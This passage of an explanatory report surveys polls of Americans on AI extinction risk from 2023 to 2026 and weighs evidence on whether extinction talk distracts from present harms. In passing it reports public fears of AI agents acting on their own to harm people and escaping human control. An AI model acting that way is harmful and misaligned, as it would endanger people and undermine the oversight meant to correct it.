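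The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Public First found that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, a gap of 10 points. Most of Trump's voters therefore disagreed with him. The gap was 24 points in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". YouGov's question measured how strongly people felt and covered every risk of AI, including those that the left cares about more. Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, found that politics had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, but that conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

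### September 2026

Five pollsters asked about AI in the month after Coxon's resignation, and all found a worried public. In the Politico poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. The news agency Anadolu rounded the 63% total up to "about two-thirds". Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people.

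We cannot tell how much of this the September alarm caused, because pollsters had mostly not asked the same questions in August. Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. 53% said more harm, about the same as in March. This is weak evidence about the fear itself, since a warning about extinction could frighten people without changing what they expect of their own daily lives. It does suggest that the public had a negative view of AI well before Coxon posted anything. In March, Quinnipiac had also found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

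How radical Americans looked on AI policy depended on the options pollsters gave them. In Public First's poll for Politico, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose a pause in the first poll would probably have been content with a slowdown if Public First had offered it. CBS News summarized its own poll by saying that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

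In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### From 4% to 76%

Pollsters have published figures between 4% and 76% for the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity, and most of the difference comes from what they asked. The lowest figures are from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April 2023, eleven days after YouGov's large poll. Rethink Priorities asked how likely people thought extinction was within a stated time, and which of several threats was most likely to cause it.

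The American magazine The Argument began a poll of 3,008 registered voters at the end of May 2026, and 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Pollster and date | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | AI is the likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | 9% |
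| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | 22% |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
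| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% |

The first three rows and the fifth come from the same month, so events can't explain why they differ. How concerned someone is depends on both how likely they think extinction is and how much it would matter. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, and would then be counted in YouGov's 46% but not in the 22%.

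Words such as "eventually", "could" and "potentially" raise the figure further, because anyone who answers no is claiming to be sure that the threat will never arise. Adding a condition has a similar effect. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to do significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could agree with that, and significant harm need not mean extinction.

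YouGov has also asked about the end of the human race without mentioning AI, and 41% were concerned that "a technology" would cause it. AI is a technology, so this figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone, but it is lower than YouGov's 2023 figures for AI. The polls have different dates, but mentioning AI probably makes the danger easier to picture. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were similarly inconsistent when a question mentioned loss of control.

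For these reasons, readers can learn little from a headline such as "73% fear extinction" without seeing the question. The most reliable comparison is between answers to the same question at different times, as in the Monmouth and YouGov polls.

### What people worry about when nobody asks

A pollster who asks about extinction raises the idea with people who may not have thought about it for months, and they can easily say they are concerned. Jain's poll is useful because it also asked voters for their top two issues, and 6% chose AI. While 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only about 2% both thought it was likely and ranked AI that high. The other 4% or so who chose AI were presumably thinking of something else, perhaps jobs or data centres.

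Jain's title overstates the case a little, because someone who puts rent and health care first may still care about AI. But the answers are odd if people mean them literally, since a voter who really thought a machine was likely to cause human extinction would have a strong reason to put AI first. Many respondents probably hold the belief loosely, or expect extinction too far in the future to see any use in voting on it. The poll also came before the break-ins and resignations of the following months, and the 6% may have grown since.

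People also worry less about extinction from AI than about many other dangers. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. In YouGov's poll on technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. Travis M. compared 16 worries about AI and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control were clearly the top three.

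When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. The poll came three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when the alarm had perhaps never been stronger. Still, a third of respondents is a large share to see autonomous machines as the greater danger, and some of the 52% may have been thinking of a human-made catastrophe, such as an engineered virus.

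In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that he worried most about losing his job and could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. People can evidently want protection from both dangers at once, which counts against the claim that one fear drives out the other.

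### *Nature* against the doomsday talk

That claim was common in the summer of 2023, after the extinction statement. An editorial in the scientific journal *Nature* on 27 June, headed *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and hinders regulation of the harm AI is already doing.

*Nature* gave two reasons. First, the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, talk of extinction lets a small, rather uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about risk, while the people AI already affects have little say. *Nature* was mainly worried about governments and who advises them, and neither reason depends on what ordinary readers think.

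Others described how talk of extinction could distract from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of AI Now, said that people were using a "ghost story" to hijack attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. Joy Buolamwini, whose tests had exposed errors in face-analysis programs, said in October that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

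Huw Price, the philosopher who had helped to found the Cambridge centre, and Matthew Connolly replied to *Nature* that August in *Nature and the Machines*. They called the editorial a serious failure of judgement, arguing that influential people are expected to consider what happens if they are wrong and that *Nature* had not. They argued that discussing the danger wastes some time if it is small, but everything could be lost if it is real and *Nature* persuades scientists to drop the subject.

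This is a good reply to the words "stop talking" but a weaker one to the rest of the editorial, because it doesn't rule out that the talk distracts from present harms. A regulator who spends five years on superintelligence and neglects biased software will also have failed real people if superintelligence never comes. Price and Connolly would presumably answer that this loss is smaller, but that depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the two sides already disagreed about.

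Evidence can help answer the separate question of whether talk of extinction does distract anyone from present harms. The answer may differ for readers, editors, foundations and parliaments, because their attention is limited in different ways.

### Readers

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the best result.

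Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and some about the benefits of AI. They then reported how worried they were about different dangers. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the groups should have been alike beforehand, and any later difference between them should come from the headlines. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about catastrophe should have worried less about bias and jobs than the others did.

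Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not change how worried they were about present harms. According to the University of Zurich's own summary, people in every group were much more worried about present harms than about extinction. This makes the first finding more convincing, because worry about bias and jobs started high and could have fallen a long way.

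The experiments could still have missed a small distraction effect. If each had 3,600 participants, with 1,200 reading each of the three kinds of headline, a fall of less than about 4 percentage points in the share of worried people could be mistaken for chance in any one experiment. Combining the three experiments would lower that threshold, and nothing in the published results suggests a larger effect.

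The experiment's design has more serious limits. A questionnaire lets people say they are worried about everything, but an hour spent reading about superintelligence can't be spent on something else. Participants also read a few headlines once, while the critics were complaining about months of them. A closer test of this complaint would ask people to divide a limited amount of money or time among the dangers, then question them again weeks later.

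Google searches are a rougher test but cover a longer period. In the months after the letters of 2023, people in the United States and elsewhere searched more for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics", and for several of the critics, including Buolamwini and Whittaker. Some critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before, and the counts for Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender jumped suddenly. Reporters covering the letters needed opposing views, and the critics were the natural people to call. The alarm may therefore have brought the critics an audience.

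Interest in AI as a whole was rising at the time, which could have raised interest in both extinction and present harms even if the first was holding back the second. A simple statistical model designed to remove this general rise shows mostly no effect of interest in extinction on interest in present harms. The exceptions are a negative effect of 0.3 standard deviations for copyright and a positive one of the same size for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation. Both are small, since a rise of 0.3 standard deviations takes a subject from the middle of its usual range to about the 62nd percentile. The model also assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

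### Editors

Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines themselves, so their experiments can't show how editors use limited space. An editor who puts Coxon on the front page must take another story off it, but that could be football or one of the product announcements that made up so much of AI coverage, rather than a story about biased software.

The content analyses partly support this, because articles about ethics and articles about threats increased together in American newspapers until 2018. But nobody has checked whether stories about present harms became rarer in the weeks when extinction dominated the news, in June 2023 or in September 2026. The claim about editors is the easiest of the four to test, because the articles can be counted.

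### Funders

If talk of extinction had taken money from work on present harms, the organisations doing that work should have found it harder to raise funds in 2023. Two large American foundations, Ford and MacArthur, fund several of them. The table compares grants from before the extinction statement with later or larger ones from the year it appeared. The Distributed AI Research Institute is Timnit Gebru's organisation.

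| Funder and recipient | Grant made in 2021 | Grant made in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years ($114,000 a year) | $1.33 million over 3 years ($443,000 a year) |
| Ford, Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over 3 years ($333,000 a year) | $1.1 million over 2 years ($550,000 a year) |
| MacArthur, AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years ($100,000 a year) | $350,000 over 2 years ($175,000 a year) |

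All three rose. Both of Ford's grants came in August 2023, and on 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. This rules out a sudden collapse but not a slower loss, because foundations take months to decide and may have settled the August grants before the letters appeared. The grants might also have been larger without the alarm, though it seems at least as likely that the alarm helped by making foundations feel they should each have a programme on AI.

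Donors who already feared extinction, such as Musk, would probably not have funded work on present harms anyway. The donors who matter here are those who care about AI in general and have not yet picked a side, but nobody seems to have studied them.

### Lawmakers

Distraction is most plausible among politicians, because their time is limited. At the British summit at Bletchley in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that they did not mean to belittle the other harms, and that existing national and international processes were better placed to handle them. That is a fair reason for an international meeting to concentrate on a global danger. But it is also more or less what the critics had feared, since heads of government and the press were at Bletchley rather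 than at those other processes.

In the United States, by contrast, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Buolamwini, who was worried that same month about what legislators were paying attention to, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, elections and workers' rights. Most bills never become law, but later decisions on legislation don't suggest that extinction had displaced present harms either. California's governor vetoed the state's bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, and the following year Congress made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes.

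*Nature* expected fear of a powerful machine to feed a race between countries and weaken regulation. Something like this happened in 2025. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and in February Vance told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future. But the order had covered both biased software and dangerous models, and people lost both protections when it was revoked. Its opponents wanted growth and a lead over China, and they would have been just as impatient with regulators who had no concern about superintelligence.

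### Should campaigners stop mentioning extinction?

Some people who fear superintelligence have reached a conclusion close to *Nature*'s, but because they think talk of extinction doesn't work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the 2025 paper that advises campaigners to talk about everyday harms, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best at making people want to act, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests that extinction messages do poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find it hard to imagine very fast growth, and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives.

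If extinction is the weakest message, it is hard to see how it could have drawn the public's attention away from jobs and children. The paper and the critics contradict each other about ordinary readers, and the Zurich experiments favour the paper, as do Jain's voter figures of 27% and 6%.

Coxon's thread is the best evidence on the other side. It did not mention children and got 169 million views, more than any campaign about AI and jobs is known to have reached. But view counts do not measure votes or donations, and the thread was as much about irresponsible companies as about extinction, so its success may partly fit the paper's argument. Repeating the message test now with the same wording would show whether the events of September changed which messages move people.
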